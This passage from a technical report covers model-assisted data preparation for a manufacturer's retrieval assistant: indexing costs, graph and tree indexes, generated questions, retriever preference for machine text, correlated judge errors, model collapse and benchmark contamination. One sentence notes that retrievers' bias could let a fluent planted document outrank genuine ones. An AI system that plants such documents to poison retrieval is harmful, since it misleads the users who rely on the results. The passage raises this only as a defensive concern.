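Cutting a document of D tokens into chunks of c tokens makes D/c chunks. If the instructions take P tokens, enrichment sends (D/c)(c + P) tokens to the model, so doubling the document's length doubles the input. Contextual retrieval sends the whole document with every chunk, or about D²/c tokens in total. Doubling the length then doubles both the number of calls and the size of each one, which quadruples the total.

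At 400 tokens a chunk, each 30,000-token manual has 75 chunks, and the collection has 30,000.

| Method | Input per call | Calls | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary per manual | 30,000 | 400 | 12 million |
| Enrichment, with 300 tokens of instructions | 700 | 30,000 | 21 million |
| Contextual retrieval, uncached | 30,000 | 30,000 | 900 million |
| Contextual retrieval with a 3,000-token chapter in place of the manual | 3,000 | 30,000 | 90 million |

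Mangla's enrichment prompt was longer, averaging about 1,015 tokens including the chunk, which would bring the second total to about 30 million tokens. On the GPU from the earlier estimate, a 70-billion-parameter model would read 21 million tokens in about two hours and 900 million in about 88 hours.

Prompt caching reduces the difference. The 75 calls for one manual all begin with the same 30,000 tokens, so the provider can store the model's internal state after the first call and reuse it for the others. The manual has to come before the chunk in the prompt, because caching works only when the prompts begin identically. Anthropic says caching can cut costs by up to 90%. If each reused token costs a tenth of the normal price, contextual retrieval for all the manuals costs as much as about 101 million ordinary tokens. The cost still grows quadratically with document length, because every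 call includes a charge for the whole document.

Anthropic estimated a cost of $1.02 per million document tokens, or about $12 for the manufacturer's 12 million. But that estimate was for 8,000-token documents with ten chunks each, and a manual has 75 chunks, so the actual cost at those prices would be higher.

Cost also depends on the number of output tokens. Mangla's 120-billion-parameter model wrote 476 tokens per chunk for enrichment and 118 for contextual retrieval, so a contextual call cost only about twice as much as an enrichment call, despite having 5.8 times the input.

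These amounts are small for 400 manuals, but they matter more for a collection that has millions of documents or changes every week. When the manufacturer revises a manual, the context for its unchanged chunks may also be out of date, because the model wrote that context from the whole document.

### Summary trees and entity graphs

The methods so far help the retriever find individual chunks. RAPTOR is for questions whose answer is spread across several parts of a document. It cuts the document into chunks of about 100 tokens, groups chunks with similar embeddings and has a model summarise each group. It then groups and summarises the summaries, which produces a tree with the original chunks as its leaves. The index contains every level, so the retriever can match a broad question to a summary and a narrow one to a chunk. A group can include chunks from different parts of the document, so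 one summary could bring together what the K-220 manual says about dusty sites in its chapters on filters, cooling and storage.

A summary can also omit a detail that the answer needs. "Shorten service intervals at dusty sites" matches the question well but leaves out the 250 hours. The answering model should also receive the chunks that were summarized, and it should take any figures in its answer from them.

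GraphRAG, from Microsoft, builds a network instead of a tree. A model extracts entities from each piece of text, such as machines, parts and faults, along with the relations and claims that connect them. The system then divides the network into communities of closely connected entities and has a model summarise each one. This suits questions about a whole collection, such as "Which faults in our compressors trace back to the separator?", where no single passage contains the answer. The model also has to recognise which names refer to the same thing. If "intake filter" and "air filter" become separate entities, the graph loses the connection between them. If valve V3 on two machines becomes one entity, the graph contains a connection that neither manual supports.

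*GraphRAG-Bench* (2025) points out that graphs like this take the most tokens to build because the model also writes descriptions of the entities and relations. *RAGU* (2026), which presents a rival system, roughly estimates that Microsoft's system uses 40,000 tokens and costs $0.10 per document, or about $10,000 for 100,000 documents. The manufacturer will probably pay more per document if its manuals are longer than the documents behind that estimate.

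*When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026) proposes a more cautious design called EffiRAG, which limits how much the model extracts. EffiRAG uses the graph only to help find relevant chunks, and the answering model works from their original text. This is sensible for manuals, where an error in an extracted relation could otherwise reach a technician as a repair instruction.

Two simpler ways of using structure did badly in tests. Kuehlkamp and colleagues had the retriever choose five sections first and then rank only the chunks inside them. On the research papers, the chosen sections included one with the evidence for no more than 20% of the questions, and the final score was lower than with an ordinary search. Mangla's software had a model link related chunks and added the linked chunks to the results. With the same token limit, this found 10 points less of the evidence on Qasper.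 The links covered 97% of the chunks, so they hardly narrowed the search.

Neither test shows that RAPTOR or GraphRAG would fail, because most of Mangla's questions need only one passage or section. Before building either, the manufacturer should count the questions in its support tickets that need several sections or manuals. If only a few do, it could retrieve more chunks for those questions and let the answering model combine the chunks.

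### Questions written by a model

The questions a processing model writes for a chunk have two uses besides enrichment, and both depend on knowing which chunk each question came from.

They can train a retriever. Each question q forms a pair with its source chunk d⁺, and training minimises

−log [exp s(q, d⁺) / Σᵢ exp s(q, dᵢ)],

where s is the similarity of the embeddings and the sum runs over the source chunk and a set of other chunks. The loss falls as the question moves closer to its own chunk than to the others. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, describe AugTriever, a family of retrievers that learned from machine-made pairs of this kind without any human labels. With 400 similar manuals, the "other" chunks may include a passage that answers the question equally well. Training would then teach the retriever to push a good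 answer away, so each question should name its machine.

Generated questions can also test a retriever, since the right answer is known in advance. But they are usually too easy, because the model has the passage in its prompt and tends to reuse its words and ask only about what it covers. The model might write "What does milky water in the receiver tank indicate?" from section 9.2, while a technician types "k220 white gunk from drain". A technician may also ask about two things at once, or about something the manuals don't cover.

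Kuehlkamp and colleagues tried to make their generated questions for Wikipedia harder. The program chose the passages and rejected any question that shared four consecutive words with its source or had a ROUGE-L similarity above 0.35. A second model call rephrased each question, and the new version had to pass the same filter. Of 2,306 questions, 1,945 passed, and the team selected 951 to balance the types. Even so, BM25 ranked the right chunk first for 36.3% of them, compared with 22.7% of the human questions about research papers. The two collections differ, so the questions may not be the only cause of the gap.

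Easy test questions can raise scores and lead a team to choose the wrong system. Questions that share words with the documents favour BM25, which matches on words. Enriching documents with generated questions also has an unfair advantage if the same model wrote the test questions, because the two sets may be nearly identical. A related problem arises when the model that generates training data also judges the results.

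The manufacturer can avoid most of this by using its support tickets. It could take 200 real questions, find the passage that answers each one and record the cases where no passage does. For new machines without tickets, a model could write questions from a list of symptoms or the table of contents instead of the passage. People wrote the Qasper questions in a similar way, without seeing the relevant paragraph.

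### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

Enrichment and rewriting both add machine-written text to an index. In 2024, researchers reported that embedding-based retrievers ranked such text above human-written text with the same meaning, a tendency they called source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) linked this bias to perplexity, arguing that retrievers overrate text that a language model can easily predict.

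More recent work traces the preference to training. Xion and Nejdl mixed human-written passages with versions rewritten by Llama 2 and scored how well retrievers ranked each kind. The table shows Contriever's scores for the top result before and after fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with relevant passages marked.

| Data set | Before: human text | Before: machine text | After: human text | After: machine text |
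|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 27.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 31.0 |
| NQ320K | 23.5 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 32.5 |

Fine-tuning reversed the preference on both data sets. Other retrievers without this training had no consistent preference. Fine-tuning on machine-written passages produced a strong preference for machine text. Perplexity, measured with the retrievers' own encoders, agreed with relevance only about as often as chance, which is evidence against the earlier explanation.

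In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 data sets. The five that had learned mainly from labelled search data favoured machine-written text on all 14, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models varied, with GTE favouring machine-written text on 13 data sets and BCE favouring human-written text on 12. Lengthening the machine-written passages didn't reverse the first group's preference, so it wasn't just a preference for short text.

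Their explanation is that passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more fluent than the rest and use slightly rarer words. Machine-written text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to associate these features with relevance will also score machine-written text higher. However, perplexity correlated very weakly with the retrievers' scores (between −0.02 and −0.03), so fluency can explain only a small part of any ranking.

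Removing one component from each passage's embedding can also reduce the bias without retraining. If n is the average direction from human to machine text among the embeddings, scaled to length 1, each embedding v becomes v − (v·n)n. On five data sets, this left 10% to 67% of the average preference, depending on the retriever.

So only some retrievers have this preference. Huang and colleagues tested retrievers from 2020 to 2024, and their results don't cover newer embedding models built on large language models. The manufacturer can test its own retriever by having a model reword 200 manual passages, indexing both versions and counting how often each ranks higher for real questions. If the reworded versions usually rank higher, it should avoid enriching only some of the manuals, because passages from the enriched manuals might outrank better ones from the rest. The same bias could help a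 fluent planted document reach the top of the results.

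## How errors accumulate and variety is lost

Each stage of the manufacturer's pipeline works on the previous stage's output. Suppose there are four stages (extraction, generation, rewriting and annotation), and each handles 97% of records correctly. If the errors are independent, 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of records would have no faults. Of 72,000 question-answer pairs, about 8,260 would have at least one fault. With ten such stages, only 74% of records would have no faults.

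This estimate depends little on whether the stages' errors are independent. If each of the four stages fails on 3% of records, the share of clean records ranges from 88% when the failures never overlap to 97% when they always do. But one early error can also affect many records, such as when a model writes three questions from a passage with a misread torque value.

### Why a model may pass its own mistakes

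Independence matters much more for checks. Suppose 3,600 of the 72,000 pairs have wrong answers and a checker misses 20% of them, leaving 720. A second checker with the same miss rate and independent errors would leave 144. Both checkers miss a wrong answer with probability m² + ρm(1 − m), where m is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.56, about 467 wrong answers remain.

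That value comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of this overlap may come from wrong reference labels, because accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label. In a bank of ten weaker judges (five open-weight models with two prompts each), the average correlation was 0.21. By the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

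Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a cheaper, different kind of judge.

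The model that writes the answers and the model that checks them are likely to share the most errors when they are the same model. If a model reads "12 mm of play at mid-span, or 10 mm with the wide pulley" as a range from 10 to 12 mm, it will probably read it the same way when it checks the answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how many percentage points more accurate the accepted answers were than the full set. The gain was largest when a model from another family checked the answers and smallest when a model checked its own. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

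One likely reason is that many reasoning models already check their work while answering. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs, so there was little left to find in another pass. Self-checking isn't always the problem, though. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught their smallest share of errors when checking Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been hard to see.

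The manufacturer should write answers with one model and check them with a model from another family. The script that compares numbers and units also helps, because it will make different kinds of mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues store the exact source chunk with each record for the checker, because a later search might fetch a similar passage from elsewhere. Their companion study, *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), found that this helped a strong judge detect unsupported answers. Filtering on a general quality score alone made detection worse.

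### How often answers lack support

Models differ greatly in how often they invent answers that aren't in the documents. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested models with questions about facts that were in a collection and about things that weren't.

| Model | Correct on facts in the documents | Invented an answer about something absent |
|---|---|---|
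| GLM-4.5 | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.7% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.3% | 38.8% |

GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were almost equally good at finding facts, but DeepSeek-V3.1 invented answers eight times as often. A team choosing a processing model should therefore include in its tests some questions that its documents can't answer.

Measured rates also depend on the judge. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three judges labelled the same 916 answers after a model had rewritten their unsupported parts. Qwen labelled 65.2% as containing unsupported claims, while Gemma labelled 97.7%. All three judges agreed, however, that deleting unsupported claims left fewer problems than rewriting them. A percentage from one judge is therefore unreliable on its own, but the same judge can still be used to compare two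 versions of a pipeline.

False alarms are common too. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of claims that a checker flagged in four versions of a retrieval system. Only 44.7% to 50.6% of them were true hallucinations. The rest were checker errors, differences between sources, or mismatched versions of a guideline. The manufacturer would see a version mismatch if a checker compared an answer based on revision C of a manual with revision B.

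### Facts the target model doesn't know

A correct, fully grounded answer can still harm the target model if the fact is new to it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and questions about people, places and works. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

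The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. The damage came later. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 epochs. A model trained on facts it had sometimes got right scored 43.6% and 43.2%. Across all the runs, accuracy roughly followed

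accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model had learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning an unknown fact therefore cost about as much accuracy as learning a known one gained.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* confirmed the effect on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy stayed near 96% when the training set held only known facts. Training on 15,000 ordinary Alpaca examples reduced accuracy less, leaving it 7.4 points below its peak and 2.6 points below its starting level.

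In the same work, the damage also depended on what the new facts were about. The researchers taught the model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points when the invented places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", and by 2.1 points when they had random codes instead. With a million facts, the losses were 39 points for city-like names and at most 4 for codes. New facts seem to overwrite old ones that have a similar internal representation. Nobody has tested whether a name like "K-220" behaves more like a city-like name or a random code, but the manufacturer's model numbers do resemble each other.

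*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that mixing known facts back into the training data only partly prevents the damage. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's made-up answers tend to resemble the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. An assistant trained on hundreds of exact torque values it didn't know might give equally exact values for machines that weren't in its training data. If the answer in the unfamiliar examples is "I don't know", the model tends to give that answer instead.

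This may have contributed to the losses in DataPrep-Bench. The manufacturer can avoid much of the problem by putting the manual passage in the prompt of each training example, so that the model learns to read a value rather than recall it. The exact values can stay in the index. The manufacturer could also train only the attention layers. In the experiment on Qwen, this taught the model the task but almost none of the new facts, and the model kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

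### How alike the outputs are

A data set can also get worse by losing variety, even if it contains no errors. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, repeating each request 50 times. They measured the similarity between answers by the cosine between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated texts. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models returned the same motto word for word.

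Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests (0.1 to 0.2), which is a poor baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses used a river. People also favour that metaphor, so without human answers to the same request, it is unclear how much of the concentration comes from the models themselves.

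Two studies from autumn 2026 do include human text. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models with human answers in 13 languages and found that the effect generally holds across languages. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models with over 2 million YouTube comments from before the spread of language models. The models' output was less varied than the human comments under every setting.

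For the manufacturer, the equivalent of the river is probably "How often should I replace the intake filter?" A model will write versions of this question for every machine, but few questions about a compressor left outside all winter.

### Measuring variety

**Distinct n-grams.** Distinct-n measures variety as the number of different n-grams divided by the total, where an n-gram is a run of n words. "How often do I change the filter?" and "How often do I clean the filter?" together contain 12 two-word runs, of which 8 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. The measure takes seconds to compute but counts a paraphrase as variety. It also falls as a data set grows, so the team should compare samples of equal size.

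**Embedding spread** is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of texts. It counts paraphrases as similar, but one large group with a few outliers can have the same average as an even spread.

The Vendi score estimates how many different texts a set effectively contains. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for evaluating synthetic data, gives the calculation. Put the similarities of m texts in a table K, divide it by m, and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₘ, which sum to 1. The score is

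Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and m, the number of texts, if none are similar. Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 have a normalized similarity matrix with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as 1.38 texts. Ten texts in two unrelated groups of five identical copies count as 2. The score changes with the embedding model, as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out, so it is useful only for comparing sets scored with the same model.

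A diversity score can rise much more than the number of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of the pooled responses, effective rank, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, which a language model judged from the text, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and the increase was not statistically significant. The most common idea did fall from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. A persona may therefore change the wording of the manufacturer's questions much more than their subjects.

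### Getting variety back

Using several generators helps somewhat, by keeping individual responses from becoming more repetitive. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on data from one generator, several generators or people. The variety of words within a response scored 75.1 before fine-tuning. It fell to 73.1 with one generator, but rose to 75.5 with several and 76.6 with human data. Variety across different responses was highest with one generator, at 53.7, compared with 53.0 with several and 52.1 with human data.

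Tripto and colleagues got closer to human variety by also giving each model a different subject or tone, taken from clusters of real comments. The manufacturer could do the same with its tickets by assigning noise complaints to one model, leaks to another and installation questions to a third.

Prompting also affects variety. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that prompts asking for twenty examples at once produced 25% to 28% less repeated phrasing than prompts asking for one, presumably because the model generates each new example with the earlier ones in context. *VOYAGER* (2025), a method that searches for varied examples without training, reached 4.12 times the Vendi score of default prompting on reasoning tasks, with no significant loss of quality.

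*Gap Detection* (2026) tested a method that steers a model towards gaps in the existing texts. In tests over five generations, the method raised the Vendi score by 1.4 with GPT-4o-mini, 3.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.5 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with simply accumulating data, but lowered it by about 2.5% with Qwen.

Real material is the most obvious source of variety. In *From Real to Synthetic* (2025), instructions based on real sources had the highest Vendi score, a measure of variety, of the synthetic sets compared. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) built versions of a school mathematics data set from different numbers of real problems. With 0.1% of the problems as seeds, GPT-4.1 wrote 999 new problems from each seed, and with 10% it wrote nine from each. The measured variety of these sets correlated with the results of a small Llama model trained on them. The manufacturer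 has years of tickets, so it has no reason to generate 72,000 pairs from twenty seeds.

A filter for near-duplicates can remove repetition afterwards, but it can also remove technical examples that differ only in a key detail. CuratorKIT rejects a new example if its embedding similarity to an accepted one exceeds 0.92. The similarity between "What torque do the K-220's cover bolts take?" and the same question about the K-240 could easily exceed that, and the filter would then reject the only example about one of the machines. The team should run the filter separately for each machine to avoid this.

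### Model collapse

If a team repeatedly trains a model on text generated by the previous one, the losses can accumulate. Researchers call this model collapse, but they disagree about its definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to the disappearance of rare cases.

Rare cases can disappear by chance alone. Suppose 1,000 training examples include 100 rare faults with two examples each. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new examples, which replace the old ones. Each new example has a 0.2% chance of covering a given fault, so the chance that none of them cover it is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%. A fault with no examples can't return, because the next model isn't trained on it.

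| Rounds of replacement | Rare faults remaining, on average | Examples about rare faults, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 86 | 200 |
| 2 | 72 | 200 |
| 3 | 61 | 200 |
| 6 | 42 | 200 |

The total in the last column doesn't fall, because the surviving faults replace the lost ones. A team that counted only "rare fault" examples would not notice the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) observed something similar with pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, more than a fifth of the generated images still counted as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Random disturbance of the images had moved some other items into the bag category and typical bags away from its centre.

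Real models also lose rare cases systematically. If a low temperature or a strict judge removes 20% of the rare examples in each round, only 26% of their original share is left after six rounds, however large the data set is.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

The outcome depends largely on whether real examples stay in the training data. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, each training set contains m fresh real examples and N − m generated by the previous model. If rare cases make up 5% of real data and the model has stopped producing them, a training set with 40 fresh real examples still has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of including at least one, so the loss is no longer permanent.

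In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small language models on children's stories. The error on test stories rose when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

They also explain the result for linear models. When new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total after n rounds is proportional to n. When data accumulates, the output of round i is only 1/i of the data, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If each round of replacement adds 1 unit of error, the totals after ten rounds are 10 units with replacement and at most 1.55 with accumulation. Using more synthetic data isn't enough by itself, because if the set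 grows each round but contains only the latest model's output, the contributions shrink only as 1/i, and their sum grows slowly without limit.

Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly in an experiment with generated faces, and details such as glasses disappeared. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models but that some models collapse anyway. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data doesn't generally remove the harm as long as a fixed share of the data is synthetic. It compares the mixture with the same amount of real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing. The two results are compatible because a model can stay somewhat worse without getting worse every round.

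Most downstream pipelines go through only one round. The manufacturer uses a model that somebody else trained to generate pairs from its manuals, then trains its assistant once. The next version can start from the same manuals, so this is much closer to accumulation than to replacement. The immediate danger is that a single model's output is narrow, even in the first round.

The assistant's answers could still end up in later training data by accident. Support staff may paste them into tickets, and next year's team may collect those tickets as human-written examples. If the company also deletes old tickets after two years, generated text gradually replaces human-written text. To prevent this, the manufacturer should mark every answer that a model helped write, keep the original tickets, and generate new pairs from the manuals instead of from earlier pairs.

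## Contaminated tests and biased judges

The manufacturer has to test the assistant to find out whether a change to its pipeline helped, but processing models can raise the test score without improving the assistant. They may put reworded test questions into the training data, so that the assistant has in effect been trained on the test. If the model that wrote the training data, or a closely related model, also grades the answers, it may give higher scores to an assistant whose writing resembles its own.

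### Reworded test questions

Decontamination, the removal of test content from training data, is fairly easy when a training example copies a test question. A semantic duplicate is harder to find because it teaches the solution in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The test task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training task is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two tasks have the same solution.

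Spiesberger and colleagues call training on such items soft contamination. Preparing data with models can cause it in several ways. A team may use benchmark problems as seeds, as DataFlow did with MATH. A rewriting operator may reword a question copied from a test, or a generating model may reproduce a problem from its own training data.

To see how common this is, the team searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The search covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 GB of text. An embedding model ranked the training texts by their similarity to each test item. Gemini 3 Flash then judged 100 close candidates per item from each of five training sets, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash flagged.

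The search found a semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 76% of the programming contest problems in a CodeForces test set. Checking only the closest match would have found a duplicate for just 28% of the CodeForces problems.

These figures rely on a broad definition of a duplicate. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only the algorithm. A good programming textbook would contain many such duplicates, and few people would consider it cheating to study one. But the search covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so the true share may be higher.

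Spiesberger and colleagues then applied several published decontamination methods to the confirmed pairs. The table shows the share of pairs that each one removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared run of 50 characters | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.8% | 0.04% |
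| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The comparison is a little unfair to these methods, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and may have removed the easiest cases. But filtering can miss simple copies too. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team had reported a score on it and has since fixed the error.

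### How much duplicates raise a score

About 40% of the MBPP candidates in the top 0.1% by similarity were real duplicates, which gives about 4 duplicates of any given test item per 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). Spiesberger and colleagues tested this rate of duplication on MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries with two suspects each, because Olmo 3's data seemed to contain no duplicates of it.

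The researchers fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second training set, they replaced 500 of these with four rewordings of each of 125 MuSR stories. In a third, they used exact copies instead. The table shows the models' accuracy, after ten epochs of training, on another 125 stories that had no duplicates in the training data.

| Target model | Ordinary data | With reworded duplicates | With exact copies |
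|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on reworded duplicates raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points on stories the models had never trained on. A team therefore can't detect contamination by comparing the contaminated half of a test with the clean half, since accuracy may rise on both. In a separate experiment, training on the non-duplicate texts closest to MuSR left accuracy almost unchanged, so a similar topic isn't enough to raise it.

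Spiesberger and colleagues call the result shallow generalisation, meaning that the gains extend to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that they don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. The related benchmark for MuSR was TrueDetective, where Olmo 3 scores 28% and guessing scores about 24%, so a real improvement might not have shown up. The contaminated Qwen3 model improved modestly on TrueDetective. Duplicates of MBPP tasks also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like ordinary learning.

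The size of the gain is also uncertain. The base models started at 50% to 55%, and guessing between two suspects scores 50%, so some of the improvement may come from learning how to approach this kind of puzzle. Olmo 3 showed no gain after five epochs, and its later lead was partly due to accuracy with ordinary data falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. The amount of duplicates used in training may also be higher than is realistic for many benchmarks. MBPP tasks are easy enough for a beginner, and easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. On ZebraLogic, reworded duplicates barely helped, and one version lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

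Whether shallow generalisation matters depends on what the score is for. If the manufacturer's test resembles the questions technicians will ask, the manufacturer wants an assistant that has learned to answer such questions. But the score is misleading if the manufacturer uses it to predict how well the assistant will answer questions about a new machine.

### Why matching words finds so little

However, an audit from April 2026 seems to show less contamination in rephrased pretraining data than in the original web pages. Niklaus and colleagues counted the documents that share ten consecutive words with a benchmark and found 735 per billion tokens in the rephrased data, compared with 841 in the original pages. In the worst case, 0.057% of the generated documents had such an overlap, a share they called negligible.

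That result rules out widespread copying, but it gives little information about rewording. Suppose a test contains the question "How often does the K-220's intake filter need replacing if the machine works at a dusty site?" It has 17 words and therefore eight ten-word runs, all of which include the ninth word, "replacing". If a processing model changes only that word, to "changing", none of the runs match and the contamination filter finds no overlap.

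Rephrasing breaks up runs of words, so the count could fall from 841 to 735 even if rephrasing preserved the meaning of every test question. Matching shorter runs would catch more rewording but would also flag many harmless texts, since phrases like "how often does the" are common. In addition, the audit examined pretraining data, where four duplicates of a test item have much less influence than they would in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples.

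### Searching by meaning

The alternative is an embedding search followed by a judge, the method used to find the duplicates in Olmo 3's data. With 200 test questions and 72,000 training pairs, the manufacturer could have a model judge the 100 training pairs closest to each question. At about 700 tokens a call, the 20,000 calls would process 14 million tokens, slightly more than the manuals contain. Embedding so few pairs would take little time. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 GPUs for their 260 GB.

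They also labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge. It caught at least 96% of the pairs in which the training example stated the same task as the test item. It did worse when the training task was more general and included the test task, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It also flagged up to 5.5% of pairs that weren't duplicates. At that rate, 20,000 candidates could produce about 1,100 false alarms, so a stronger model or a person should review the flagged pairs before anyone deletes them.

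A similarity threshold can't replace the judge, because even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, between 15% and 40% were not duplicates. A small fine-tuned classifier may be able to replace it. Two such classifiers, trained on the judge's labels, found 84% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 89% for MBPP, and about 97% of their flags were correct. These figures measure agreement with the larger judge, so the classifiers may share its mistakes.

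*Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (Mehta, 2026) compares methods for detecting contamination using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of duplicates found with the share of flags that are correct. On paraphrases, matching 13 words scored 0.40, while embeddings with a GPT-4 judge scored 0.81. On examples that resembled a test only in concept, they scored 0.17 and 0.55. The evaluation was small and artificial, and the paper gives two different figures for the best earlier method on conceptual overlap, so the ranking is more useful than the exact scores.

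The manufacturer also has to decide what counts as contamination for factual questions. A training pair about the K-220's filter interval is a semantic duplicate of any test question about that interval, but the training may be meant to teach that fact. The test question still measures whether the assistant learned it. To measure how the assistant handles unfamiliar material, the manufacturer should keep whole manuals out of the training data.

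Holding out random pairs wouldn't achieve this. If a model wrote three pairs from each page and the team holds out a random 10% of the pairs, the chance that the training data contains at least one other pair from the same page as a given held-out pair is 1 − 0.1², or 99%.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Many tests use a language model to grade open-ended answers. A judge that favours its own answers would skew the scores, but this bias is hard to measure. A strong model may rate its own answers higher because they are better. When it picks its own wrong answer, the cause may be uncertainty rather than bias, since a model that can't answer a question probably can't grade answers to it either.

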